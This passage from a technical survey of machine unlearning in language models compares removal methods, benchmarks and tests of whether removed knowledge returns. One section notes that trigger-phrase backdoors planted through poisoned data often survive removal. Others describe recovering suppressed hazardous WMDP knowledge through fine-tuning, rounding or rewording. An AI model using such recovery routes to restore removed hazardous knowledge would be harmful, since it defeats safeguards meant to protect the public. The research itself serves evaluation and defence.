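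Yu and colleagues therefore tested whether the order matters within a few steps. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on four datasets: instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They varied whether the refusals came first, second, third or last, then applied the same removal procedure to the refusals in every model.

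The results depended heavily on the order in which the model had learned the material. In Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of a refusal by 14.9 if the model had learned refusals first, but by only 2.9 if it had learned them last. Across three removal methods and five models, the most recently learned material was forgotten most slowly in 13 of 15 cases. (The paper reports one exception, but its table contains two.) In some models, the effect of removal on accuracy in school mathematics varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order.

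Training order also affected whether the same removal procedure, applied to the same data, suppressed only a particular wording or had a broader effect. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a model two wordings of the same unsafe answers and then removed one of them. In four of six training orders, only the targeted wording became less likely, while in the other two, both did.

These findings do not cover procedures that use the retain set, prepare for deletion during training or come with certified guarantees. Developers of large language models mostly try to avoid the drawbacks of those procedures, so most practical methods for such models use only the forget set or add a limited sample of other text. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveys gradient-based methods for language models, and none of the families it reviews produces a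 model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

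## Benchmark studies of removal methods

Most methods for removing knowledge from a language model come without a proof that they work, so researchers judge them by experiment. A benchmark supplies material to remove, questions about that material, and other questions that the model should still answer well. Scores have improved since the first methods of 2023, but some of the highest-scoring models behave quite differently from a model retrained without the material.

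### Pushing an answer's probability down

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of work up to August 2026, write the objective behind most of these methods as a weighted sum. Without an optional penalty for moving far from the original weights, it is

L = L_forget + λ L_retain.

L_retain is usually the ordinary training error on text that the model should still handle well, and λ sets its weight. The methods differ mainly in L_forget.

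Gradient ascent, which Jang and colleagues applied to language models in 2023, minimizes the training error on the forget set with its sign reversed. For a single token (a word or piece of a word) to which the model gives probability p, the reversed error is log p, which falls without limit as p approaches zero. The gradient on the token's logit has size 1 − p, which is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.999 when p is 0.001. In ordinary training the gradient has the same size, but it shrinks as the model learns because p rises towards 1. Under gradient ascent it is largest when there is almost nothing left to remove, so training keeps changing weights that the model needs for everything else.

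Lizzo and Heck (2026) report in *Unlearning in LLMs* that the method is unstable at scale and often damages unrelated abilities. In *ZeroUnlearn*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it to remove 1,000 facts from a Llama model with three billion weights. The probability of the removed answers fell to zero, but so did accuracy on neighbouring facts, and perplexity on ordinary text rose from 12.9 to more than 1,000. A variant called gradient difference adds the retain term to counter this damage, but L_forget still has no lower limit.

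Negative preference optimisation (NPO), from 2024, changes the forget term itself. It starts from the DPO error for a preferred and a rejected continuation, and drops the preferred one. Let r = π(y)/ρ(y) be the probability of a forget-set answer under the model in training, divided by its probability under the original model. Up to a constant factor, what remains of the DPO error is

L_forget = (2/β) log(1 + rᵝ),

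which cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ). At the start r is 1 and so is this factor. With β = 1, the factor is down to 0.02 once the answer has become a hundred times less likely, so the push fades as the removal succeeds. If β is close to zero, the factor stays near 1 and NPO turns back into gradient ascent. SimNPO, a later variant, does without the original model and adjusts for the length of the answer.

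### Changing activations or supplying new answers

Representation misdirection (RMU) works on activations instead of answers. Its designers pick one layer and a random vector u of length 1. If h(x) is the layer's activation vector for a text x and h₀(x) is the original model's, the two terms are

L_forget = average of ‖h(x) − cu‖² over text on the forget topic,

L_retain = average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over other text,

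where c sets the length of the target. Both terms have a minimum of zero, so training can settle. If it succeeds, the later layers receive nearly the same meaningless vector for every text on the topic and have little to work with. A model that had never seen the topic would not behave like this. It would process the text in its usual way and guess.

Eldan and Russinovich (2023) train the model to produce substitute text. In Lizzo and Heck's summary, the method starts by training a second copy of the model further on the material to be forgotten. Tokens with higher logits in this copy than in the original model are most closely tied to that material. Eldan and Russinovich then replace distinctive expressions with generic ones, generate an alternative label for each token, and fine-tune the original model on these labels. For example, to remove the Harry Potter novels, they might change the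 label after "Harry's best friend is" from "Ron" to some other common name. The training objective is bounded because the model is again lowering its error on specific text. Yoon and colleagues class the method as knowledge editing because the model learns a new answer.

### Solving for the new weights

Two methods from 2026 calculate the new weights with a formula. Both edit a matrix W that turns an input vector k inside one layer into an output Wk. Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *GROM*, add a matrix E to W. With one input k_f from the forget set and one input k_r from the retain set, a simplified version of their objective is

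‖Ek_f − d‖² + ‖Ek_r‖² + μ‖E‖²,

where d is the change they want in the output for k_f, and μ penalises large edits. The best E is

E = d k_fᵀ (k_f k_fᵀ + k_r k_rᵀ + μI)⁻¹.

Suppose both inputs have length 1 and μ is 0.1. If they are at right angles, the edit achieves 91% of the desired change for the forgotten input and does not change the retained one. If their cosine similarity is 0.8, the forgotten input gets 81% of the change and the retained one gets 14%. At a similarity of 0.95, the figures are 64% and 31%. The more alike two inputs are at this layer, the less the edit can separate them, so it damages closely related knowledge most.

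The choice of d depends on the benchmark. When the benchmark scores generated text, d lowers the logit of the correct next token, weighted by how distinctive the token is. A word equally common in the forget and retain sets gets a weight of 0, and a surname ten times rarer in the retain set gets 0.9. On multiple-choice tests the answer is only a letter, so lowering the logits of content words does little, and Batorski and colleagues use a random vector instead, as in RMU. Fitting the edit to the test's format makes it harder to know what a good score would mean under a different test.

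Lin and colleagues multiply the matrix W by two others, instead of adding to it, to get PBW. P is a projection that deletes every direction spanned by the layer's original outputs for the facts to be removed. They calculate B so that inputs about those facts lead to a neutral output, such as the one for ending the text, while the outputs for 100,000 encyclopedia inputs change as little as possible.

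Since P comes last, no output of the layer can have a component along the deleted directions. Removing 50 facts deletes at most 50 of the thousands of directions in a typical layer. Removing 1,000 facts could delete 1,000 directions, and the researchers switch to an additive edit that they find by gradient descent for removals of that size.

### A gate in front of an unchanged model

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, leave the model's weights unchanged. Their method, ARIA, reads the model's activations through a sparse autoencoder as the model generates text. A small detector, trained by logistic regression on the autoencoder's units, assigns a score g(s) to the text so far. The original model continues if g(s) is below a threshold τ; otherwise, ARIA returns "I don't know".

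The researchers prove that errors can come only from the detector. If it misses 2% of the cases on the forget topic, the average leak is at most 2% of the worst possible leak. The false-alarm rate sets the same kind of upper limit on the loss of other abilities. The proof assumes that the substitute reply leaks nothing, and the error rates have to hold for the questions people actually ask.

ARIA's gate is a classifier, like the toxicity filter, and what it learns depends on its contrast class. Li and colleagues traced several false alarms to a unit that responds to confident openings such as "The correct answer is". These openings were common in the forget set but are unrelated to cybersecurity, the topic to be removed. Anyone with the weights can also run the model without the gate.

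### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers who work on image classifiers can often retrain a network for comparison, as Bourtoule and colleagues did when they tested SISA. TOFU makes this practical for language models. It consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, so a model has no information about them until researchers fine-tune it on the answers. Researchers then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors from the fine-tuned model. To get a retrained model for comparison, they only have to fine-tune the original model again without those authors.

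TOFU's main score, forget quality, compares the model under test with the retrained one. For each question, a program calculates how probable the correct answer is under each model, relative to some incorrect ones. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, then checks whether these ratios differ between the two models. The score is the test's p-value. A value near zero means the models clearly differ, while a high value means the test found no sign of a difference.

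MUSE uses longer texts, either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. For the novels, the retain set is a fan wiki about them. MUSE measures whether the model repeats passages word for word, whether it can answer questions about them, and whether an attacker can tell that it trained on them. MUSE supplies a retrained model, but Yoon and colleagues point out that only the privacy measure uses it directly. On the other two measures, a lower score counts as better.

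RWKU tests the removal of real-world knowledge with fill-in-the-blank prompts, questions, privacy attacks and prompts designed to trick the model into answering. It has no retrained model for comparison, so Yoon and colleagues regard it as a test of how well suppression holds up.

WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so a model without this knowledge should get about 25% right. Researchers usually report the score alongside the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. Removal methods use a set of documents, and the test questions were written independently of them, so a method that only stops the model from repeating the documents will not do well.

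### Invented authors, news and novels

Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on TOFU using Llama-3.1-8B in *TULIP*. One of them, LUNAR, moves activations towards those that normally lead to a refusal. For each correct token, their own method, TULIP, finds the layer from which that token stays the model's top choice. It then trains the activations there to be at right angles to the vector that raises the token's logit. They measured retained ability as the average overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers on other questions.

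| Method | Forget quality, 1% removed | 5% removed | 10% removed | Retained ability, 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| NPO | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| SimNPO | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| RMU | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| LUNAR | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| TULIP | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

The older methods' scores drop sharply as the forget set grows, partly because the test becomes more sensitive with more questions. It compares 40 questions when 1% of the authors are removed and 400 when 10% are removed. A gap of 0.2 between the two distributions gives a p-value of about 0.4 with 40 questions and less than one in a million with 400. The good scores in the first column are therefore weak evidence that those models match the retrained one. TULIP's 0.72 on 400 questions is much stronger evidence. On a smaller Llama model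 with three billion weights, however, TULIP scored only 0.16, below LUNAR's 0.37.

In one example, the researchers asked the models for the name of a geology author born in Karachi on a certain date, who is called Hina Ameen in the training data. The retrained model gave an invented name, Anaya Jehangir, and the TULIP model also gave an invented name. The RMU and SimNPO models still gave the real name. SimNPO had lowered the probability of the original sentence, but the model began its answer with different words and still produced the name. The LUNAR model output a statement that the name was not provided.

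Batorski and colleagues tested several methods on MUSE. Scores in the table are out of 100. "Repeats" measures word-for-word repetition of the forget set, "forget" measures knowledge of its content, and "keep" measures knowledge of the related retain set.

| Model | News: repeats | News: forget | News: keep | Books: repeats | Books: forget | Books: keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 | 99.6 | 58.3 | 67.0 |
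| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.3 | 53.8 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 56.9 | 37.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.7 |
| SimNPO | 2.3 | 44.8 | 39.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.3 |
| GROM | 15.7 | 24.0 | 26.4 | 2.4 | 36.9 | 65.6 |

On the news articles, NPO almost stopped the model from repeating passages but left most of its knowledge of their content. GROM came closest to the retrained model in repetition on both collections and nearly matched it in privacy scores. It took about 20 seconds, compared with 36 to 54 minutes for SimNPO. The researchers rank GROM first on both collections. But on the news articles it removed half of the model's related knowledge, more than NPO or SimNPO did, and on the novels it left more of the unwanted knowledge than retraining did.

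### Hazardous topics

Two of these studies include WMDP's biology questions, with different models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: WMDP biology | Llama-3-8B: MMLU | Zephyr-7B: WMDP biology | Zephyr-7B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73 | 65 | 65 | 59 |
| Gradient difference | 27 | 26 | 50 | 48 |
| NPO | 27 | 51 | 50 | 48 |
| SimNPO | 25 | 44 | 46 | 51 |
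| RMU | – | – | 45 | 51 |
| GROM | 29 | 55 | – | – |
| TULIP | – | – | 37 | 53 |

The Llama results come from Batorski and colleagues, and the Zephyr results from Kim and colleagues. No method in either study reduced biology accuracy to chance without lowering the MMLU score by at least ten points. In Zephyr, cybersecurity knowledge was easier to remove than biology knowledge. TULIP lowered cybersecurity accuracy from 42.7% to 26.7% and the MMLU score by only 0.3 points. MMLU includes questions on biology and medicine, so some of the MMLU loss from removing biology may reflect closely related knowledge rather than general ability.

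The same method can perform very differently in two studies. Gradient difference ruined the Llama model in one, while in the other it lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by only 11 points but removed less knowledge. Both teams also compared their own method with rival methods, and a rival method's results depend on how carefully it was tuned.

In tests by Li and colleagues, ARIA reduced accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions to 0% and lowered MMLU scores by 0.5 points for one small model and 1.4 for another. A model without the knowledge would still guess right about a quarter of the time, but models treated with ARIA score zero because they answer "I don't know", which is never one of the four options. The two models, with 1 and 1.5 billion weights, had answered only 32% to 33% of the questions correctly before removal, so they had little hazardous knowledge to remove.

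### Losses next to the target

A test of general ability can miss damage to closely related knowledge. When Lin and colleagues removed 1,000 facts with the gradient version of their method, perplexity rose only from 12.9 to 13.1, but accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 20.6% to 12.4%. The method reduced the probability of the removed answers to zero on that collection of facts, but only from 33.8% to 25.3% on another collection, ZsRE.

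Batorski and colleagues repeated a smaller ZsRE test from that study, with 50 facts and the same Llama model. The closed-form version of ZeroUnlearn lowered the average probability of the removed answers from 32.8% to 27.9%, while GROM lowered it to 3.5%. Neither method noticeably harmed neighbouring facts.

Kim and colleagues tested the same six methods on PISTOL, a benchmark of invented contracts in which related knowledge is again the difficulty. A model has to forget one sales contract between two companies that also appear in other contracts. On Llama-2-7B, TULIP had a forget quality of 0.80 and no other method exceeded 0.25, although LUNAR kept slightly more of the other knowledge.

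Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, compared eight methods without proposing one of their own. They wanted three models that write computer code to stop suggesting functions that Python libraries have marked as outdated. They kept a test case only if the model really did suggest the outdated function in at least one of five attempts, which gave more than 7,000 cases. They then checked three kinds of side effect:

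- whether the model still used the other functions it had suggested in the same place
- whether it completed similar but unrelated code as before
- whether it could still solve general programming problems

Gradient ascent, SimNPO and training on random answers cut the outdated functions to less than 6% of completions on average, but they also disrupted much of the model's other behaviour. NPO disrupted less but left more of the outdated functions in place. Gradient difference had the best balance between removal and preservation, although it did poorly on Llama-3 and biology. Its better result here may be due to the retain set, which Liu and colleagues built from acceptable completions that the model had produced for the same code. The retain term therefore protected the behaviour most at risk. They also found that functions which became outdated after a model's training data ended were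 considerably harder to remove.

### When refusing beats retraining

Suppose a benchmark asks 100 questions about authors a model should forget. The retrained model answers 15 correctly, because an author's name and birthplace are often enough to guess facts such as the language she writes in. A second model refuses all 100 questions. If the score is the share of questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the refusing model gets 100% and the retrained model gets 85%. Yet the refusing model differs from the retrained one on every question, because it refuses both the 15 that the retrained model answers correctly and the 85 that it guesses wrong.

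In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the retrained model correctly predicted 61% of the tokens in answers about authors it had never seen, given the question and the earlier part of the answer. Much of any answer is ordinary grammar or repeats the question, so a method that lowers this figure to zero has also removed the model's ability to predict those ordinary words.

Batorski and colleagues' overall score for TOFU gives equal weight to retained ability and the average of three measures of failure on the forget set. With 5% of the authors removed, the retrained model scores 0.71, gradient difference 0.77 and GROM 0.79. A model that refused every question about the forgotten authors and was otherwise unchanged would score about 0.81. On their overall score for the MUSE news articles, gradient ascent scores 46.6 and the original model 40.5, although gradient ascent left the model unable to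 answer anything.

ARIA's results depend on the measure. On R-TOFU, a version of TOFU for models that write out their reasoning, it reached 97% on a measure of forgotten answers, compared with 52% for the retrained model. On TOFU, it scored 0.01% on forget quality, which compares the model with the retrained one. This was the lowest score of the five methods tested, but the others were also below 4%, and the test was poor because the small model had hardly learned about the authors it was supposed to forget. Its answers overlapped with the reference answers by 37% before removal and by 34% after retraining without those authors.

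Xu and colleagues propose reporting forgetting, side effects and retained ability separately, each with a threshold that researchers set before the test. If the three are combined into a single score, a large gain in one can hide a large loss in another.

### Whether suppression is enough

Yoon and colleagues, who object to benchmarks that reward models for withholding answers, note that several later papers used TOFU but left out its retrained model. They also want benchmarks to test what a model learned from the forget set beyond the answers in it. Poisoned training data is a good example, where an attacker plants a few items that make the model misbehave whenever a certain phrase occurs. A model retrained without those items would not misbehave this way. Yoon and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pawelczyk and others in which existing removal methods often failed to remove such behaviour.

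But many people who ask for removal only want the model to stop producing something. Yoon and colleagues raise this objection themselves and accept that suppression is often enough. A programmer who no longer gets outdated suggestions has no reason to care whether the old function is still in the weights. For some purposes a retrained model would be worse, because it may invent an author's name where a refusal would be more honest, or reveal a private fact that also occurs elsewhere in the training data. Retraining may also be infeasible for the largest models.

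Yoon and colleagues reply that removing knowledge is still a different goal from suppressing it, even if removal is harder. A developer who can't retrain the model could compare it with the last copy saved before training on the disputed data, or could claim only suppression and test for that.

The relevant results therefore depend on the purpose of the removal. If a person has asked a company to delete her data, ARIA's refusals do not meet the request, even if nobody ever extracts the data. For hazardous knowledge, matching a retrained model matters much less, and a score of 0% on WMDP is not a flaw. The difficulty of extracting the knowledge matters most, and a fixed list of questions cannot measure it. People may be able to extract the knowledge by rewording the question or, where the weights are public, by fine-tuning or compressing the model.

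## Tests of whether removed knowledge can be recovered

A model can give the same wrong answers and refusals whether knowledge has been removed or only suppressed. To tell the two apart, a recovery test changes the model or its input slightly and measures how much of the knowledge comes back. The most common change is further training, but a model that answers correctly after training on the removed facts may have relearned them.

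### Training on some facts to test for others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this difficulty by splitting the forget set. They applied a removal method to all the facts, retrained the model on one part, T, and tested it only on the other part, V. Because training on T cannot teach the facts in V, if accuracy on V rises, the weights must still have held those facts, and the retraining must have weakened whatever was suppressing both parts.

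This reasoning works only if the facts are independent. If V included the birth year of the chemist in the earlier example and T included her twin brother's, a model could infer her birth year even after a perfect removal. Deeb and Roger therefore chose facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out.

Researchers check this assumption by giving the same retraining on T to a control model that was never trained on either part. The control's score on V can only come from guessing, practice with the question format, or links between the facts that the researchers overlooked. If the tested model scores well above the control on V, that is evidence of stored knowledge.

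Deeb and Roger define complete removal in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity helps to predict another. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after removal. Removal is complete if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Their example is the year the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after a complete removal should not be predictably different. High accuracy on V shows that the removal was incomplete, but low accuracy doesn't show that it was complete, because another kind of change might still bring the facts back.

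### Facts learned in pretraining

The experiments mainly used the version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights, and four datasets.

| Dataset | Content | When the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into ten broad subject areas | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Questions on biology and cybersecurity, with near-duplicates filtered out | Pretraining |
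| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random years of birth | Fine-tuning |

Each test used five parts of 157 questions each, four for T and one for V. For MMLU, each part was a whole subject area, so T and V covered different fields. The filter for WMDP kept only 785 of 3,260 questions.

Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and a third method that trains the model on sentences stating wrong answers. They tuned each method so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. They used plain sentences for the removal and multiple-choice questions for the retraining and final test. They calculated a recovery rate by dividing the model's accuracy on V after removal and retraining by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining.

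For the three pretrained datasets, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. However, a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so if the original model scored 80%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 31%. A rate of 88% would then mean a score of about 70%, which is 83% of the original model's advantage over guessing.

The need to protect other abilities does not fully explain why the methods failed. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the Years dataset so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining still restored much of the accuracy on dates. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy in a model released by RMU's designers.

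The never-trained control covered only the invented birthdays, because it is hard to find a comparable language model trained on nothing about the 20th century. For the other datasets, the argument depends on whether the researchers chose questions that are hard to guess. The wrong options for a date were often only a few years from the right one, so an educated guess would help little.

### Facts added by fine-tuning

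On the invented birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers were below 35%. The never-trained control was at most 31.2% accurate. If the original model scored close to 100% on these birthdays, the two methods left little knowledge that this test could detect.

An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite, that retraining recovered the information. That version's dataset listed some names twice with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found and fixed the error, and most of the information no longer came back.

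They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easier to reverse, but they had only one fine-tuned dataset. This conjecture matters for benchmarks such as TOFU, which add invented facts by fine-tuning, because a method that removes those facts may do much worse on knowledge from pretraining.

A low recovery rate could also mean that the test is too weak to find hidden facts. To check this, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew still contained the facts. They trained only the first half of the layers on invented birthdays, until accuracy reached 98%, then applied gradient difference only to the second half. The retain set was other invented birthdays, so the model had to suppress some people's birthdays and not others. Afterward, accuracy was 35% on the forget set and 82% on the retain set. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the forget set to 83%, so the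 test can detect even quite selective suppression.

These results are from 2024 and concern early methods, but later work has confirmed them for RMU. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) briefly retrained 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B after attempts to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and a newer variant, Adaptive RMU, regained 30. Some versions regained little, either because the removal had wrecked the whole model or because it had hardly changed it. A low recovery figure is therefore evidence of successful removal only if the model first lost the knowledge and still works.

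### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied how models that recover removed knowledge differ from those that don't. They call forgetting reversible if brief retraining restores performance on the forget set, and catastrophic if performance on other material collapses too. Ideally, forgetting is neither reversible nor catastrophic.

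In one experiment, researchers applied 100 successive removal requests to Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, using gradient ascent on scientific abstracts and computer code. They then retrained the model on the entire forget set. The original model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. "Drift" in the table measures how far the average activations for forget-set text have moved from the original model's, averaged over the layers.

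| Learning rate (size of training steps) | Forget set, after removal → retraining | Retain set, after removal → retraining | Drift, after removal → retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% | 9.6 → 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% | 133 → 105 |

The last two models have almost equally poor accuracy after removal. Even before retraining, however, activation drift is more than ten times larger in the model that failed to recover. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the weight changes. Small changes can disrupt the final output while leaving earlier processing mostly intact, but large changes in many layers compound one another.

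The return to 80% on the forget set is weak evidence that the knowledge had survived, because the retraining taught exactly that material and pushed accuracy above its original level. The rise in retain set accuracy from 6.2% to 65.0% is more informative. The retraining data contained none of that set, so most of the ability must have still been in the network before retraining.

Xu and colleagues also report a case of "seemingly irreversible" forgetting without collapse. They combined gradient difference with WAGLE, a technique that changes only the most influential weights. After 50 requests, accuracy on the forget set had fallen to 37.8%, and retraining on half of the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. In a run with larger steps, accuracy fell to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it to 31.5%.

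This recovery test was much weaker than the others in the paper. In the main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance, but here the retraining included no forget-set material. The removal also lowered performance on the retain set by 10 to 14 percentage points. The result is useful because it shows that the forgetting persists through ordinary further training, but it doesn't show that the forgetting would withstand an attempt to reverse it.

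### Rounding the weights

Some removed knowledge returns without any further training. To save memory, people often compress a model by storing each weight in four bits, which allows only 16 values within a group of weights. Suppose the available values are 0.1 apart and removal changed a weight from 0.41 to 0.44. Both round to 0.4, so compression undoes the change. Zhang and others found in a 2025 paper that this rounding can restore much of what a model had apparently forgotten.

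Batorski and colleagues repeated the test on MUSE with SimNPO and their own method, GROM. As before, "repeats" measures word-for-word repetition and "keep" measures related knowledge.

| Model | News: repeats, full → 4-bit | Books: repeats, full → 4-bit | Books: keep, full → 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3 → 45.8 | 99.6 → 94.5 | 67.0 → 50.6 |
| Retrained | 20.8 → 19.7 | 14.3 → 14.1 | 74.5 → 62.1 |
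| SimNPO | 2.3 → 38.7 | 0.0 → 72.5 | 48.3 → 52.4 |
| GROM | 15.7 → 13.5 | 2.4 → 2.9 | 65.6 → 45.1 |

After rounding, the SimNPO model repeated the novels almost as readily as the original model did after rounding. Its score for knowledge of related material rose slightly, while the other three models' scores fell. Both changes are consistent with rounding reversing the removal and the damage the removal caused.

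GROM and the retrained model stayed low after rounding. Batorski and colleagues conclude that GROM removes the content instead of hiding it with tiny adjustments. The test shows that GROM's changes are large enough to survive rounding, but it leaves open whether the content is gone, because a large change could block a fact without erasing it. Rounding was the only recovery test in their main experiments, so those experiments don't show how GROM would perform under retraining.

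### Reading the activations

Researchers can also look for the removed answer inside the model. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a small test model that no longer produced a secret phrase after an edit, although a probe could still detect the secret perfectly. Failing to find a signal is less conclusive because, as Deeb and Roger point out, probes perform poorly on RMU models even though people have extracted the knowledge by other means.

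Kim and colleagues retrained a model on TOFU without 5% of its authors, and it predicted 61% of the tokens in answers about those authors. When the researchers replaced its activation vector at one layer with that of the model trained on every author, this rose to 100%. The vector therefore contained enough for the later layers to produce the right word, even though the retrained model had never seen the facts. A model that still forms such a vector may need little change to start answering again.

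*Measure, Don't Optimize*, by Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), tested whether traces of this kind predict recovery. Their measure, J-Access, estimates how the remaining layers would transform an activation and converts the result into a ranking of words. For questions the model no longer answers with the author's name, J-Access records how often part of the name ranks in the top ten. They rescaled the result so that 0 matches a model trained without the forgotten authors and 1 matches the original model. If traces appear in 60% of questions for the original, 10% for the model trained without the authors and 40% for the model under test, the score is (40 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 0.6.

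They applied this to 398 public models that had gone through one of eight removal methods on TOFU. Of these, 85% had more traces than the model trained without the authors, and for 73% the difference was statistically significant. The median score was 0 for NPO, 0.62 for SimNPO, 0.88 for RMU, and 1, the same as before removal, for a method that trains the model to reply "I don't know".

Song and colleagues ran a recovery test much like Deeb and Roger's on a subset of these models. They retrained each model on some of the forgotten authors and tested it on others. As a control, they gave the same retraining to the model that had never seen any of these authors. They counted an answer as revived if its overlap with the reference answer rose from less than half the original model's overlap to at least half. They then subtracted the control's revival rate to remove the share that new learning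 could explain.

Models with higher J-Access scores recovered removed knowledge faster and more fully. The score indicates how vulnerable a model is overall, but it did not predict which facts would come back. When the researchers trained models to lower the score directly, the score fell but more knowledge came back under retraining. The training had apparently moved the knowledge to where the score did not detect it, without removing it.

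### Recovery through related entities

One possible reason that training on one author brings back another is that the removal method adds a general tendency not to answer, which retraining on a few authors weakens for all of them. Another is that the model stores separate entities in overlapping directions. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, report that removing one entity can damage others with similar activations, even when their meanings are unrelated. They warn that simply restoring a damaged entity can also revive the one that the provider had to remove. Removed knowledge could therefore return through a routine repair, without an attacker.

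*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested whether indirect questions can recover removed knowledge by comparing questions about a single fact with questions that require several steps of reasoning. For five removal methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, the multi-step questions recovered more in most of the models tested. The paper concludes that removal blocks the direct path to a fact but leaves the surrounding relations in place. Some of those relations may be knowledge the model was meant to keep. A model never trained on the fact could also answer if the rest of its training data implied it, as with the chemist's twin. These results therefore need to be compared with results from such a model before they count as evidence that removal failed.

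### Methods designed to withstand retraining

Some methods, such as RepNoise, are designed to make removal hard to reverse. RepNoise adds noise to a model's activations for harmful material so that the material is harder to restore through later fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger tested a model supplied by RepNoise's designers. After searching through many training settings, they fine-tuned it to the same accuracy they reached by fine-tuning the original model.

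*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) explains why many removals are easy to reverse. It breaks the change that removal makes to the activations into separate directions and proves, for a simplified linear model of training, that each one returns towards its original value exponentially. After t steps, the recovered share is

1 − exp(−cσ²t),

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction and c is a constant. If cσ² is 1, 95% of the change is gone after 3 steps. With a hundredth of that variance, the same recovery takes 300 steps. A removal that acts on these minor directions should therefore last longer, which is the idea behind the paper's method.

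According to the formula, a small σ² delays recovery but doesn't prevent it, so anyone willing to train for longer can still recover the information. The delay may deter casual misuse, but it doesn't meet Deeb and Roger's definition of removal.

A method can pass a recovery test without removing any knowledge from the model. The clearest example is ARIA, a detector that sits in front of a model and leaves its weights unchanged. Li and colleagues report that three recovery attacks, covering changes to the weights and to the way the model generates text, altered ARIA's forgetting scores by less than 1%. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their own test could also miss facts if a method hid each one in a different part of the network.

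The results for GROM and ARIA come from the teams that designed them. Likewise, the claim that TULIP withstands rounding and reworded questions comes from its designers, Kim and colleagues. Designers choose which attacks to try and how hard to try them. No one showed that RepNoise's protection could fail until outsiders ran an extensive search.

### What fast relearning proves

Many researchers retrain the model on the removed material and treat a quick recovery as a sign that the knowledge was never gone. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* reports that the secret returned after one to three training steps, depending on which part of the model the researchers had edited, and infers from a one-step return that the edit had removed nothing. But the unedited model needed two steps to reach the same threshold, and the comparison doesn't include a model that never saw the secret, which might also need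 three steps. The probe's perfect score is better evidence that the secret was still there.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compared models that had gone through removal with models retrained without the forget set, giving both the same five forgotten examples. With two removal methods, SSD and POUR-D, the models reached 90% accuracy on new test examples of the forgotten material sooner than any retrained model that reached that level. Related knowledge helps both kinds of model, so it can't easily explain the difference. With a third method, SCRUB, the model also recovered quickly, but it had lost all its accuracy on retained material. With a fourth, Amnesiac, the model did not recover in the time allowed.

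The evidence that a model's weights still hold removed knowledge is even stronger when that knowledge has little to do with the retraining data. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that fine-tuning on a small amount of WMDP's biology material also brought back forgotten cybersecurity knowledge. Biology texts don't teach cybersecurity, so the weights must have held it. Fine-tuning on material unrelated to either domain had no such effect. This rules out the explanation that any further training would restore the knowledge, and suggests that one mechanism was suppressing both domains.

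The secret in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* likewise stayed hidden, with a probability below 0.3%, through 50 steps of training that left it out. Suppression can thus survive training on other data, even though training on the suppressed information reverses it almost immediately. A developer who tests a removal only with ordinary fine-tuning could easily mistake suppression for erasure.

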